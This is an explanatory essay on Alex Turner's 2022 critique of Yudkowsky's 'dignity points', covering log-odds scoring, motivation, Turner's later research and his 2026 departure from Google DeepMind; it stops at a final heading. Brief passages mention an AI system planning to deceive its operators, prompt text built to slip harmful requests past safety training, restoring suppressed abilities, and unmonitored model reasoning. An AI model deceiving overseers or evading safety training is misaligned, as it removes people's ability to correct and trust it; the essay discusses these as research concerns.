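# Alex Turner's 2022 argument against motivation by "dignity points"

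## What are dignity points, and why did Yudkowsky propose them?

Dignity points are a way to score work on reducing the risk that artificial intelligence wipes out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed them on April 1, 2022, in a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He had worked on that risk for about two decades and thought humanity would almost certainly not survive. He wrote that people who shared this forecast should stop tying their emotions to survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. On April 10, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who was finishing a doctorate at Oregon State University and who posts as TurnTrout, published a reply on the same forum. Turner accepted the forecast for the sake of argument but objected to the advice, which he thought would make people like him search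 less hard for plans that would succeed.

The MIRI of the title is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2022 it was known for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, above all very capable ones, to pursue the goals their makers intend. (It has since changed course: MIRI (2024) reported a shift from technical research to public communication and policy.)

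Yudkowsky's forecast rests on the claims that alignment is very hard and that nobody gets a second attempt. He set out the case at length two months after the post, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). An early example there is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about the game of Go after roughly a day of playing against itself. He took this as a reason not to expect AI to level off near human ability. He also argued that failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal, because if a system far beyond human ability had the wrong goals, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

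In the April post, Yudkowsky sketches how this might happen. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, does research that might at best let someone at the AI company DeepMind warn that a half-trained system could be planning to deceive its operators, but nobody would know how to build a system that wouldn't. The managers, with competitors close behind, would find good reasons to carry on. Even if DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. People in these debates call such an outcome "doom", meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control caused by AI.

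### From the success curve to log odds

Yudkowsky pictured humanity's chance of survival as an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The horizontal axis is how well humanity is handling the problem, and the vertical axis is the chance of success. The curve is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Someone who believes the world is near the middle can see good work raise the chance of success. Yudkowsky placed the world far to the left, in what he called the basement of the curve, where the same work raises it by almost nothing. He wrote that doubling humanity's chances there only takes them from 0% to 0%. Those figures are rounded, and his point about motivation was that people also round such small chances to zero emotionally. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the Secular Solstice gatherings, compares the effect to floating-point underflow, where a computer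 stores a very small number as zero.

Yudkowsky defined dignity using the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds 1 to their base-2 logarithm, or one "bit". On this scale, the S-curve relating progress to the chance of survival becomes a straight line, so a given amount of progress counts the same when survival is very unlikely as when the odds are about even. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns humanity one bit of dignity, even if both the old chance and the new one round to zero.

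Starting from a chance of 0.1%, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Doublings of the odds | Odds of survival | Chance of survival | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| 9 | 512 to 999 | 33.9% | 13.5 points |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% | 16.7 points |
| 11 | 2,048 to 999 | 67.2% | 16.6 points |
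| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% | 2.8 points |

The first doubling gains a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth gains almost seventeen. But the tenth gains that much only because nine others came before it, so in that sense someone who contributes the first has done as much as someone who contributes the last. Yudkowsky agreed that if enough people earned enough bits, humanity would survive. He told readers not to get their hopes up, though, because he expected a handful of projects to earn a few bits while bad news took others away.

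Doubling the chance roughly doubles the odds only when the chance is small. Going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six, a gain of about 2.6 bits. According to Massey University's *Binary Logistic Regression*, a statistics course text, log odds change by about the same amount for equal multiplications of the chance when it is near zero (5% to 10%, or 10% to 20%), and for equal additions when it is near one half.

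The scale can help people who disagree about the risk of doom agree on how much a development helped. Suppose a breakthrough persuades a pessimist to lower the risk from 99% to 98% and an optimist to lower it from 20% to 10%. The optimist's estimate moves ten times as far in percentage points, but in log odds of survival the pessimist moves by 1.01 bits and the optimist by 1.17, so they roughly agree on how much the breakthrough was worth. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared this to a combination lock in the dark, where learning the first digit is worth about 3.3 bits whether the lock turns out to have three dials or ten.

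Yudkowsky also used dignity in something like its ordinary sense, meaning how the end would look to somebody reading humanity's tombstone. It would look better if the managers of the fatal project had heard a warning and gone ahead anyway than if nobody had known how to produce one. Even a failed attempt to produce the warning would look better than none, for example if the latest system stored its data in a slightly different format and nobody had time to adapt. He judged MIRI's work the same way, because without it people might have faced the end wondering whether one serious attempt would have been enough. He also said that anyone who helps humanity die with one more dignity point dies with a hundred of their own.

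### What the score was for

The most obvious reason Yudkowsky proposed dignity points was to keep people working. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a reader's short summary, says that people who care about a goal but think they can do nothing likely to achieve it tend to do nothing, rather than whatever would help most. Survival is all or nothing, but a dignity score rises a little with each useful act, which gives people something they can obtain.

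Hope would also keep people working, but Yudkowsky's second reason for proposing dignity points was that a certain kind of hope damages judgement. A person meets an unpleasant fact, reasons that if it is true everyone is doomed anyway, and decides to plan as though it were false. Yudkowsky argued that even if staking everything on one unlikely assumption could be justified, it could be done only once, and in practice people do it again with the next unpleasant fact. Someone who makes four independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 625. According to the 60-second summary, a false belief distorts the beliefs connected to it by inference, while a changed goal leaves a person's picture of the world alone. The best action for the new goal may not be the best action for the old one, but on the summary's reading, Yudkowsky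 thought this was the smaller distortion.

Yudkowsky wrote that death with dignity means "going on mentally living in the world you think is reality", in a passage that Jeffrey Ladish quotes with approval in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He thought any real chance of survival also depended on this. In his view, if humanity survives, it will be through a miracle, meaning a surprise that breaks his model of the situation in a good direction, and somebody will have to be in a position to use it. People who have already assumed one particular miracle are badly placed to use a different one. For example, in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky wanted the capacity to run sizeable machine-learning projects, staffed by trustworthy people, without publishing the results. He had only a few ideas for such projects and called them stupid, but he thought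 that any world that got its miracle might well need the capacity, so it was worth building early.

His third reason was ethical. People who believe that everyone is about to die may conclude that anything is permitted, and some will start to consider fraud, sabotage or worse. Yudkowsky answered one such suggestion in the comments by pointing out that even if someone did the bad thing and it worked, everyone would almost certainly die anyway. The plan would do near-certain harm for a tiny chance of benefit. Such acts also hurt everyone else working on the problem, because they damage the reputations of the people who are gathering resources and watching for a miracle. He made a similar argument about lying. If good people lied whenever the stakes seemed high enough, their words would carry no information and they could no longer coordinate, even with each other. Asking "Is this dignified?"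 tends to stop such plans early, before people convince themselves that the expected benefits outweigh the harm.

The support for the score is mostly introspective and doesn't amount to evidence that it works. Yudkowsky had found this way of thinking relatively motivating, and he suggested it to others who shared his pessimism.

### How much of it was a joke?

The post's April Fools' Day date made readers unsure whether to take it seriously, and Yudkowsky deliberately added to the confusion. The post ends with a Q&A, and the last question is whether it is all an April Fools' joke. He replied, "Why, of course!" and then called the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate.

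A colleague at MIRI soon posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had read and endorsed. The colleague wrote that the title and the answer to that last question were jokes, but the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, allowing for loose figures such as "0%". The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and that they did not all share Yudkowsky's numbers. In the colleague's survey of them about a year earlier, the five who answered put the risk of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

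Evidence from before April supports the serious reading. Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say nearly everything in the post on days other than April Fools' Day, and the phrase about dying with more dignity appears in the November 2021 discussion. Even so, Speyer later quoted the definition of dignity at length and admitted to not knowing how far Yudkowsky endorsed it.

### Where log odds and probability come apart

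The score has a technical problem unrelated to Turner's objection. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and somebody could take a gamble that would change it to either 1% or 0.01%, each equally likely. The expected log odds would stay about level, because a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall cancel out on a logarithmic scale, but the expected chance of survival would rise to about 0.5%, five times the starting figure. Anybody who wants humanity to survive should therefore take the gamble, even though it adds almost no expected dignity points.

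Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the two measures rank plans in the same order if all the uncertainty is folded into one overall chance of survival for each plan. The rankings can differ when people average the score over what they might later find out. A commenter under the post gave the example of a chance of survival that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But averaging the log odds of the two possibilities gives a score equivalent to a chance of only about 0.32%, which is worse than the flat 0.5%. The same prospect therefore ranks higher or lower depending on whether the uncertainty is resolved before or after the scoring. Somebody who maximised the average score could even have a reason to avoid learning the truth, although dignity points were meant to keep people honest about reality. Averaging log odds also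 violates the standard von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of rational choice, under which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. If the only outcomes that count are survival and extinction, that average is just the probability of survival, up to a choice of scale.

The answer in the comments uses an analogy with betting to treat log odds as a guide to short-term choices, with probability as the long-term aim. A gambler who stakes the whole bankroll on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it comes out ahead on average, but after ten such bets in a row has only about one chance in 800 of not being broke. With many bets still to come, it is better to stake a fraction of the bankroll each time and let the gains multiply. The gambler's goal is still money, and the logarithm of money is only a useful measure along the way. Similarly,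 log odds are a sensible target while there are further chances to improve them, no opportunity is in sight to raise the probability a lot at once, and humanity is still at the low end of the curve.

The commenter who had raised the problem was only partly satisfied. Somebody who expects the log odds to keep improving should already hold a higher probability today, because an estimate should take expected improvements into account. But the commenter accepted the score as a heuristic, much as programmers may reward a game-playing AI for clearing levels when they want it to finish the game. That seems about right, and it also means that a person who faces one large gamble, with none to follow, should put the points aside and ask which choice gives humanity the better chance.

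## Why does Turner think dignity points motivate badly?

In the last part of his post, Turner rejected the advice to stop investing emotion in survival and aim for dignity points instead. His objection was only about motivation. He granted Yudkowsky's forecast and agreed that people have to keep it in mind while they plan, because finding a plan that works requires knowing in detail what could go wrong. He also said more than once that he was speaking only for people whose minds work like his.

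He made the argument mostly through an example and a long quotation. Put into steps, it comes to something like this:

1. Looking for a dignified plan is a different activity from looking for a plan that works, even if the same plan would turn out best on both counts.
2. A person can look for a plan that works while remembering that they will probably fail.
3. People easily convince themselves that a plan is dignified, and find it much harder to convince themselves that a plan will work.
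4. So a person who is looking for a plan that works will search longer and harder, and will tend to find better plans, including more dignified ones.
5. So people like Turner, who want humanity to survive, should aim at survival.

Turner's argument depends mostly on the claim that people settle too early for dignity. He took this claim from an essay that Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008.

### The vault

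Turner describes a person whose mother is starving inside a vault. The person is not a burglar, professionals secured the door, and the mother will probably die before it opens. Turner then imagines the person getting advice modelled on Yudkowsky's, which is to look for dignified plans that would let them take advantage of a miracle if the installers happened to make a mistake, but not to expect to open the door or get their hopes up.

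The advice sounds grotesque, because anyone in that position would look for a way to get their mother out. Turner argued that they could do so while knowing how unlikely they were to succeed. On Yudkowsky's definition, the most dignified plan is the one that most improves the mother's chances, and Turner thought someone trying to free her was more likely to find that plan than someone looking for dignity. He returned to the vault at the end of the post, this time with his mother, father, brother and the rest of the planet inside it.

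The example is persuasive partly because nobody in it needs motivating. People whose mothers are starving behind a vault door will look for a crowbar without encouragement, and the emergency is over fairly soon. Yudkowsky was writing for people who might give up on a problem that lasts for years. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed nearer 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree. The vault example shows that a person who is already desperate to succeed has no use for dignity points, but it tells us little about what would help somebody who has stopped trying.

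### Trying to try

Turner quotes Yudkowsky's (2008) essay *Trying to Try*, which begins with Yoda's line in *Star Wars*, "Do, or do not. There is no try." Yudkowsky recalled that he used to think this was stupid, since no plan is certain to work. He changed his mind by thinking about a person who sets out to flip a switch. That person will look for the plan most likely to flip it and carry the plan out, taking for granted that it could fail. Somebody who sets out to *try* to flip the switch may have a different goal, which is to have a plan that might work. For an ideal planner the two goals would be equivalent, but people who are satisfied with having a plan tend to drop the requirement that it be as good as possible.

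Yudkowsky's example was a person who wants to try to make a million dollars and buys a lottery ticket. The person did try, and even did their best with the resources available, since they had only one dollar left after lunch. He thought almost anything could meet the standard of "maximising the chance of success with available resources". The first plan that comes to mind will pass, and anyone who doubts that it is the best can invent a worse one for comparison. Whatever the person feels like spending counts as "available", even if the task might cost three times their life savings. Time can be an excuse in the same way. *There is no try*, an essay on the same Yoda line, suggests giving up the word "try" for a few weeks to notice the difference between taking useful action and waiting until it is safe to say that one tried.

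Turner quoted the lottery passage and the essay's ending, in which Yudkowsky tells readers to win or fail. He thought this older attitude was wise and healthy and the newer one was not, and he said in a footnote that his point was not to catch Yudkowsky in a contradiction. He was right to argue this way, because a contradiction would show only that Yudkowsky was wrong in 2008 or in 2022, not which. It's also unclear whether there is a contradiction, since someone could think "win or fail" is a good rule when winning is a realistic possibility and a bad one when failure is almost certain. Turner therefore needs the essay's account of how people settle for too little to be right even when the odds are terrible.

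The support for this is a set of recognisable examples, and readers of *Trying to Try* offered counterexamples. Stuart Armstrong had tried to become a historian and failed, then tried to become a mathematician and succeeded. He thought it would have been dumb to put everything into the first attempt. That is sensible for careers but hardly applies to human extinction, because nobody could try something else afterwards. Another commenter tried things to gain information. A second rocket might blow up like the first, but this time he would be recording the telemetry. This is a stronger objection to Turner, who told readers to search only for plans that actually win, because the most useful next step may be a test that will probably fail. He could answer that a person who badly wants the rocket to fly will run the test anyway, as part of a longer plan.

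A goal can also be obtainable without being easy. In the discussion of *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a defender of Yudkowsky's advice pointed to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to their last breath without starting to believe in a miracle. Any soldier can achieve that goal, and it rules out stopping early, but a soldier could still achieve it while following a bad plan, which was Turner's main worry.

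### Feelings and beliefs

One reader of the 2008 essay said that announcing "I will do X" felt like dishonest overconfidence if X would probably fail. Another replied that this was the point, since someone running ten miles who repeats "I'm strong, I'm fast" will do better than someone who repeats "I'm weak, I'm slow". But Yudkowsky warned against this kind of motivation in 2022, because it relies on a belief that may be false.

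Turner avoided the bargain by separating feelings from beliefs. In another footnote, he wrote that a person can feel strong, and work on the problem as hard as they can without burning out, even if they expect things to end badly. He thought of certain feelings as actions that are harder to control than most. If that is right, a person in front of the vault can cultivate a feeling of determination because it helps them work, while still believing that the door will probably stay shut.

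The 60-second summary helps show how far Turner disagrees with Yudkowsky. It lists three ways for people to keep working when nothing seems likely to succeed: change their psychology, change their beliefs or change their goals. It describes the first as ideal for anyone who can manage it, but really hard. Yudkowsky proposes changing the goal. The summary even concedes that aiming for dignity is like trying to try, and defends it only as less damaging than false hope. Turner instead compared dignity with keeping the original goal and feeling strong about it. Both comparisons could be correct. Someone who can feel determined at a 0.1% chance of success doesn't need the points and may lower their standards by adopting them. But Turner's footnote doesn't explain how to acquire that ability, and people without it are left with changing their beliefs or their goals.

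### Where the two searches come apart

If people knew every possible plan's chance of success, it would make no difference whether they aimed for dignity points or for success, because the same plan would be best for both. Turner accepted this, and described dignified plans as those that maximise humanity's probability of survival. The choice of aim can therefore only matter by changing how long people search for a plan, how hard they think and what they accept as good enough.

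Suppose a sister and brother, Ruth and Sam, each face Turner's vault with a 0.1% chance of getting their mother out. Both first think of dialling combinations at random, which would raise the chance to 0.2%. Ruth is looking for dignity points, and doubling a small chance earns one, so she starts dialling.

Sam wants the door open, so he asks of each plan whether the door would open if everything the plan relied on were true. Random dialling fails this test because the door would most likely stay shut even if he dialled perfectly. He rejects a few more ideas and then thinks of telephoning the firm that installed the vault. This plan relies on the firm having kept the code, somebody answering and that person agreeing to read it out. Sam gives each of these a one in five chance, independent of the others, so the plan has a 0.8% chance of working. He still expects his mother to die, but his plan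 is four times as likely to work as Ruth's and earns three dignity points to her one.

Ruth stopped because she already had something to show for her effort, though the definition of dignity gave her no reason to stop. Three points are better than one, and Yudkowsky wrote that people who fight a little longer die with a little more dignity. If Ruth had kept looking for points, she would have thought of the telephone too. But Yudkowsky recommended dignity largely because people can actually get it. Turner's case seems strongest here, since points that people can get are encouraging but also make it tempting to stop at the first one.

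Sam's method has its own risks. If he spends all his dialling time thinking and finds nothing, his mother's chance stays at 0.1%. On these figures he should keep thinking only if he has better than one chance in seven of hitting on the telephone plan. His test is also too easy to pass if he forgets to count the assumptions. A scheme that needs ten separate things to go right, each with one chance in five, would open the door if they all did, but the chance of that is about one in ten million. Turner's argument therefore depends on his concession that planners must keep the dangers in view. A commenter who agreed with most of the post was still uneasy, because he could forget how little of the picture he saw when he was eager to win. He trusted Turner to avoid this but did not think everyone would.

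### When every plan looks like 0%

Unlike Ruth and Sam, people working on alignment mostly have no numbers to work with. The best reply to Turner starts from that difference, although it was addressed to Ladish, who also disliked the dignity framing and had proposed a replacement. The reader who wrote it argued, in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, that people can detect dignity more finely than they can detect a change in the risk of death. Someone comparing two plans may conclude that each leaves the chance of survival at 0%, and so have no reason to prefer either, but still see that one is worth three units of dignity and the other four, and choose the better one. Enough choices like that could add up to a real chance of survival. The reader called this the crux, and agreed that the dignity framing makes little sense to anyone who doubts it.

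The reader gave an example from programming. Programmers who know where a bug is should fix it, but if they have no idea where the bugs are, they can still tidy the code. Tidying doesn't fix any particular bug, but it makes bugs easier to find. The reader thought the most promising plans for AI were of this kind. Sam would reject all of them under his test, because each could go perfectly and still leave alignment unsolved. He would keep searching for a plan that passed and leave this groundwork undone.

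People can sometimes tell how much a step multiplies the odds of success without knowing the odds themselves, as with the combination lock in the dark. They can then judge a plan's dignity without knowing its chance of success, even though Yudkowsky defined one by the other. Where even the multiple is unknown, the reader's proposal has to rely on dignity in the everyday sense, and the outcome depends heavily on what a person finds dignified. The reader wanted it to mean doing sane things and caring about the result, and warned against taking it to mean not making a fuss or looking strange. Ladish pointed out that the phrase usually brings to mind terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. A person whose sense of dignity was shaped by that association might notice small differences in dignity and still favour the wrong actions. Nobody in the exchange tested whether people's judgements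 of dignity match anything that improves the odds, and a difference of one unit, which is a doubling of the odds, is hard to judge by intuition.

Turner's advice is better for thinking up plans, at least when people can say what success would require and have time to keep looking. Asking "Would this open the door?" exposes plans that could go perfectly and still achieve nothing, and a researcher can ask the same of a project before spending several years on it. The dignity question is more useful for choosing between partial steps when no one has a complete plan, if the person asking has a sound idea of what makes a step useful. One person can use both questions, and Turner nearly did. In his vault example he ridiculed looking for plans that would let people seize a miracle, but earlier in the same post he urged readers to prepare for miracles, for instance by training researchers before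 anyone knew what they would work on.

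## What does Turner propose instead, and did he follow it?

In the first part of his post, Turner called on people to prepare for miracles. He was writing for readers who might give up after hearing Yudkowsky's forecast, though he hadn't yet seen how readers had reacted and was guessing that some would. He asked them to suppose ten years were left. A natural response would be to spend that time with family and friends and take whatever job one liked. Turner said he would feel like a lazy bum or a cornered animal if he did that. He also thought it was a stupid plan for people already working on alignment, because a miracle might come after they had all stopped.

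Turner thought people despair partly because of stories. When they learn that there will be no happy ending, they conclude that they are in a tragedy, where the heroes lose heart and the fellowship breaks up. But no theorem about ideal agents implies that someone who expects a bad outcome has to be glum. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner described making a similar mistake himself. He had thought of himself as an upstart researcher on the rise, and when he hurt his hands in 2018 and could no longer type, he felt that nothing would go as it should.

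### Why good plans look alike

Turner's main argument against retreat uses instrumental convergence, the observation that the same intermediate steps help achieve many goals. An animal must stay alive, for example, both to find food and to attract a mate. Turner spent much of his doctorate on this idea. According to his personal website, TurnTrout, he proved that in certain simplified environments most possible goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. In the April post he applied the idea to people, arguing that gathering resources and building skill help in so many situations that good plans in a probably doomed world look a lot like good plans in a hopeful one.

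The theorems don't establish this, because they are about varying the goal, while Turner's advice keeps the goal of survival and varies how bad the outlook is. He could still be right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a miracle in the next ten years. If a trained community could use it 40% of the time, humanity has a 2% chance of survival. If the same people have scattered and could use it only 5% of the time, the chance is 0.25%. In a more hopeful world with a 50% chance of a miracle, the figures are 20% and 2.5%. Training makes survival eight times as likely as scattering does in both worlds, because the chance of a miracle multiplies both figures equally.

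The gain does shrink, from 17.5 percentage points in the hopeful world to 1.75 in the doomed one. Also, no one person chooses for the whole community. If 350 people contribute equally to its readiness, one person who leaves lowers its chance of using a miracle by 0.1 percentage points and, in the doomed world, humanity's chance of survival by about 1 in 20,000. That is a large effect to someone who counts billions of lives, but it may not be enough reason to stay for someone who mainly wants ten good years with their children.

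The resemblance also fails for anything whose benefits come too late. A person with a 2% chance of living beyond the next ten years has little reason to save for a retirement thirty years away, though in a hopeful world it would be foolish not to. A career that takes fifteen years to become useful can't help with a miracle in year eight. Turner's argument works best for skills that people can learn fairly quickly and use in many ways.

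### What he wanted the community to do

Turner partly addressed the burden of preparation by proposing measures that people would enjoy. He wanted a lively social scene and deep friendships even if the end was probably coming, because they would make people stronger and were worth having anyway. He agreed that civilisation was incompetent but saw no reason for the alignment community to be. It could set up institutions with better incentives and try to improve on the rest of society in childcare, healthcare and dating. He applauded Yudkowsky for funding a community matchmaker. He also wanted more people to become good managers so that research organisations could grow, but admitted that he didn't know how to achieve this.

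He suggested that people brainstorm repeatedly about which institutions might help with miracles, with large cash prizes for ideas that top thinkers agreed were valuable. His most specific proposal was that the community list possible miracles by probability, work out what researchers would need to know to take advantage of each, and train people accordingly. For example, if a breakthrough in understanding the insides of neural networks seemed twice as likely as one in mathematical theory, the community might train two people in the first field for every one in the second.

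Such a split could spread people too thinly. If it takes twenty specialists to exploit a breakthrough, dividing thirty trainees equally among six fields would leave only five in each. The list of possible miracles is harder to fix than the split, because people can only assign probabilities to miracles they have thought of. This favours general skills over preparation for any particular miracle.

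Turner's advice to newcomers was mostly about such skills. He thought Yudkowsky had little to offer people entering the field, probably because Yudkowsky was unsure what would help. Turner would first tell them that the situation was very bleak and that each of them was unlikely to save the world. If they still wanted to help, they should master deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and the science of intelligence, and practise thinking honestly and well. Those interested in theory could try AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. Others might ask whether Chris Olah needed help.

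Yudkowsky had used Olah's research as his example of work that might, at best, produce a warning that managers would ignore. Turner wanted newcomers to already have the expertise if somebody later found a promising approach. He said it would be undignified to have a massive breakthrough in alignment theory and too few people to work out its implications. This seems better than giving no answer, but Turner did not discuss the risk that someone who masters deep learning and then can't find alignment work may end up making AI more capable.

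### What he wanted from himself

Turner was more cautious about advising individuals, so he described what he wanted from himself and left readers to adapt it to their own situations. He wanted to become strong at the basics of thinking, which he distinguished from knowing many facts or having impressive skills. He had known the rules of probability for years, but in early 2022, while reading *Mad Investor Chaos*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, he began to notice how loosely he applied them. When he noticed that he believed something strongly, he now asked where he had got enough evidence to be that confident.

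One reader tested this by asking him to imagine being stranded on an endless plain on an unknown planet and to estimate his height above sea level. Turner could only reason roughly from humidity and soil. Answering a related puzzle, he said that with his new sense of probability he could also tell how little his knowledge narrowed down an answer. That is useful, but the evidence that he had become a better thinker was still mostly his own impression.

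Turner did not want people to become stronger by punishing themselves. He told readers who were having a hard time that this was OK and that they shouldn't use their guilt to make themselves feel worse. For people who thought they would be bad if they didn't do more, he recommended "Replacing Guilt", a series of essays by Nate Soares. Soares describes drawing resolve from seeing a hurting world, while others feel guilty for not doing enough. Turner also agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody can fight at full strength all the time, and that people should save some effort for when it would matter most. He wanted to push his limits without burning out, but accepted that most people might not work this way.

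### From theory to experiments

Turner's argument against dignity points assumes that people can search for a winning plan while remembering that they will probably fail, but he had not always managed this himself. In the retrospective on his PhD, he listed "Not admitting to myself that I thought alignment was doomed" among his mistakes. He suspected that he had clung to the thought that existing approaches could work, including his own method for discouraging AI systems from causing side effects. It felt safe to admit how little he expected from them only when he had another reason for hope. He realised this in the spring of 2022, around the time of the April post, and wasn't sure he had fixed the general error. His earlier hope in those approaches was close to the kind that Yudkowsky had warned about.

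His new reason for hope came from Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher, who had asked why neuroscientists don't want to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains, even though evolution never prepared people for that option. An answer might suggest how to build AI systems whose goals hold up in new situations. Turner gave this about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. He decided to publicise it quickly, though he thought he had a 95% chance of ending up looking a little silly. Commenting on the retrospective, Yudkowsky congratulated him on having acquired "that much more dignity".

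Pope and Turner developed the idea into shard theory. On this view, training gives a person or an AI system many goals, or "shards", that become active in different situations, rather than one fixed goal. For example, people may care more about a friend who is in the room because they learned to care about others mostly when those others were present. If AI systems work like this, human welfare may carry weight in their decisions even if their goals are imperfect. In October 2024, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but wished he had stated its claims more clearly and called it a "frame".

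Turner felt worse about his theorems on instrumental convergence. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the main paper, because it treats the reward used in training as though it were the trained system's goal. That problem matters for predicting what AI systems will do, but has little bearing on the April argument, which concerns people who already know what they want.

At the end of 2022 Turner switched from theory to experiments. He later gave three reasons: AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete impact; he was emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong; and Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet wasn't that productive. Turner recalls Critch advising him to do something other people didn't know how to do, then explain his theory when they asked how he had done it. These reasons fit the advice to look for plans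 that win, but Turner didn't list the April post among them.

The switch led to his best-known technical work, on steering vectors. A neural network represents its input internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another such list that researchers add to these while the network runs, to change its behaviour without retraining. Turner first used one on a network that guides a mouse through a maze to some cheese. Subtracting a "cheese vector" made the mouse ignore the cheese. He and his trainees then made a language model's writing more positive by adding the difference between its internal states for "Love" and "Hate".

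After seeing the first vector work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for large language models. Dozens of papers followed in 2023 and 2024. In November 2023 he joined Google DeepMind, where he and a colleague tried to use the technique to raise the benchmark scores of the company's Gemini models, but failed. He later worked there on training models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as a hint of what the user believes or extra text meant to get a harmful request past the models' safety training.

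Turner also became a mentor at MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. This is the part of his public work closest to the pipeline he had called for. One project trained networks to develop a chosen ability in one part, which researchers could then remove. Another dealt with abilities that developers have suppressed but further training can restore. His trainees found that teaching a fresh network to imitate the altered model makes such an ability much harder to restore. In its profile of him, *Alex Turner*, MATS calls steering vectors a "now-staple technique". Still, the projects seem to have grown out of his own research interests rather than a ranked list of miracles.

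Turner's hopes for the community worked out less well. When he launched TurnTrout, he announced that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong and that it did not meet his standards for discourse, truth-seeking or community health. He also said he missed feeling proud and grateful to be part of a community.

### "Maybe, but probably not"

Turner was already becoming more hopeful in the spring of 2022, and his later statements differ greatly from the forecast he had granted in the April post. In *Alex Turner*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his years at DeepMind, he wrote that AI would go very wrong by default but that there was still time to make it go right. In a 2025 talk at Grinnell College, his alma mater, he gave a gut feeling that the risk of extinction from AI was 10% or more. He asked whether humanity was doomed and answered, "Maybe, but probably not. But maybe."

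If the chance of survival is 90%, doubling the odds raises it to almost 95% and nearly halves the risk. Someone with that forecast can see that good work makes a difference, so they have much less need of a score to motivate them.

Turner also said in the talk that getting an AI to prioritise the goals its makers intend is not hard as a computer science problem. One commenter was shocked that a DeepMind alignment researcher could dismiss the difficulty of a problem MIRI had worked on for two decades without solving. Turner replied that MIRI had failed partly because it was philosophically confused and had made incorrect assumptions about the problem.

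If Turner is right about MIRI, its failure is weak evidence of how hard alignment is, but that doesn't make alignment easy. Another commenter in the discussion argued that today's systems are not capable enough to escape human control, and that a method that works on them may not work on systems that are, or on tasks far from anything in their training. Turner had made part of this point in the talk, where he said that nobody can yet test safety techniques on superintelligent systems, and that by the time anyone can, it may be too late to correct mistakes. He also worried that companies would put capability ahead of safety and that totalitarian regimes would use the technology. His lower estimate of the risk is compatible with serious worry, much of it about what people will do.

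### The campaign at Google

In 2026 Turner tried to stop Google, DeepMind's parent company, from giving the US military access to its AI without firm restrictions. The attempt, which he described in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), resembles the search for winning plans he had recommended four years earlier. The campaign began in January, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. It soon widened because the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which he feared would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

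Turner first considered what would change Google's mind. He expected sit-ins and strikes to fail, and Google had already ignored a large petition about its immigration contracts. He thought it could also replace a hundred ordinary research engineers, but that a few people would be very hard to replace. One of them was Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had publicly pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures asking Dean to oppose a deal that crossed those lines. He also wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, including less important provisions that Google could give up in negotiations.

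Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival that had refused the Pentagon's terms, but did not take up Turner's proposal that he lead a review body. Turner had expected this but judged the odds good enough to try. He then approached DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed the proposal to policy staff. In late April, news outlets reported that Google had signed a contract with the military. According to Turner, the contract said the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but this language was not binding and Google could not veto lawful uses.

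Turner wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal (Fortune, 2026). He resigned and published his account, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, on July 15 (Kanchwala, 2026). He had no new job and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He also connected the deal to extinction risk. Models often write out their reasoning as they work, and people can read it for signs of deception, but he argued that by default nobody with the right training would be doing so in an isolated military data centre.

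The campaign was less like the enjoyable self-improvement Turner described in his 2022 post. He wrote that anger had driven him to look for "a plan which could actually work", and that he kept a recurring phone reminder with a picture of Alex Pretti, one of the people killed. When he was scared, he thought about the shootings. This fits his earlier view that people can use feelings to help them act, even when they don't expect to win.

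In a preface to the account, which he posted on LessWrong, Turner said he could not claim to have defied and then won, but could at least say, "I defied." That is close to what Yudkowsky meant by dignity, since someone looking back on the failure would see a serious attempt. But Turner took this comfort after his plan had failed, whereas in 2022 he had objected to aiming for it while there was still a plan to find.

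## How did others respond, and what did they suggest?

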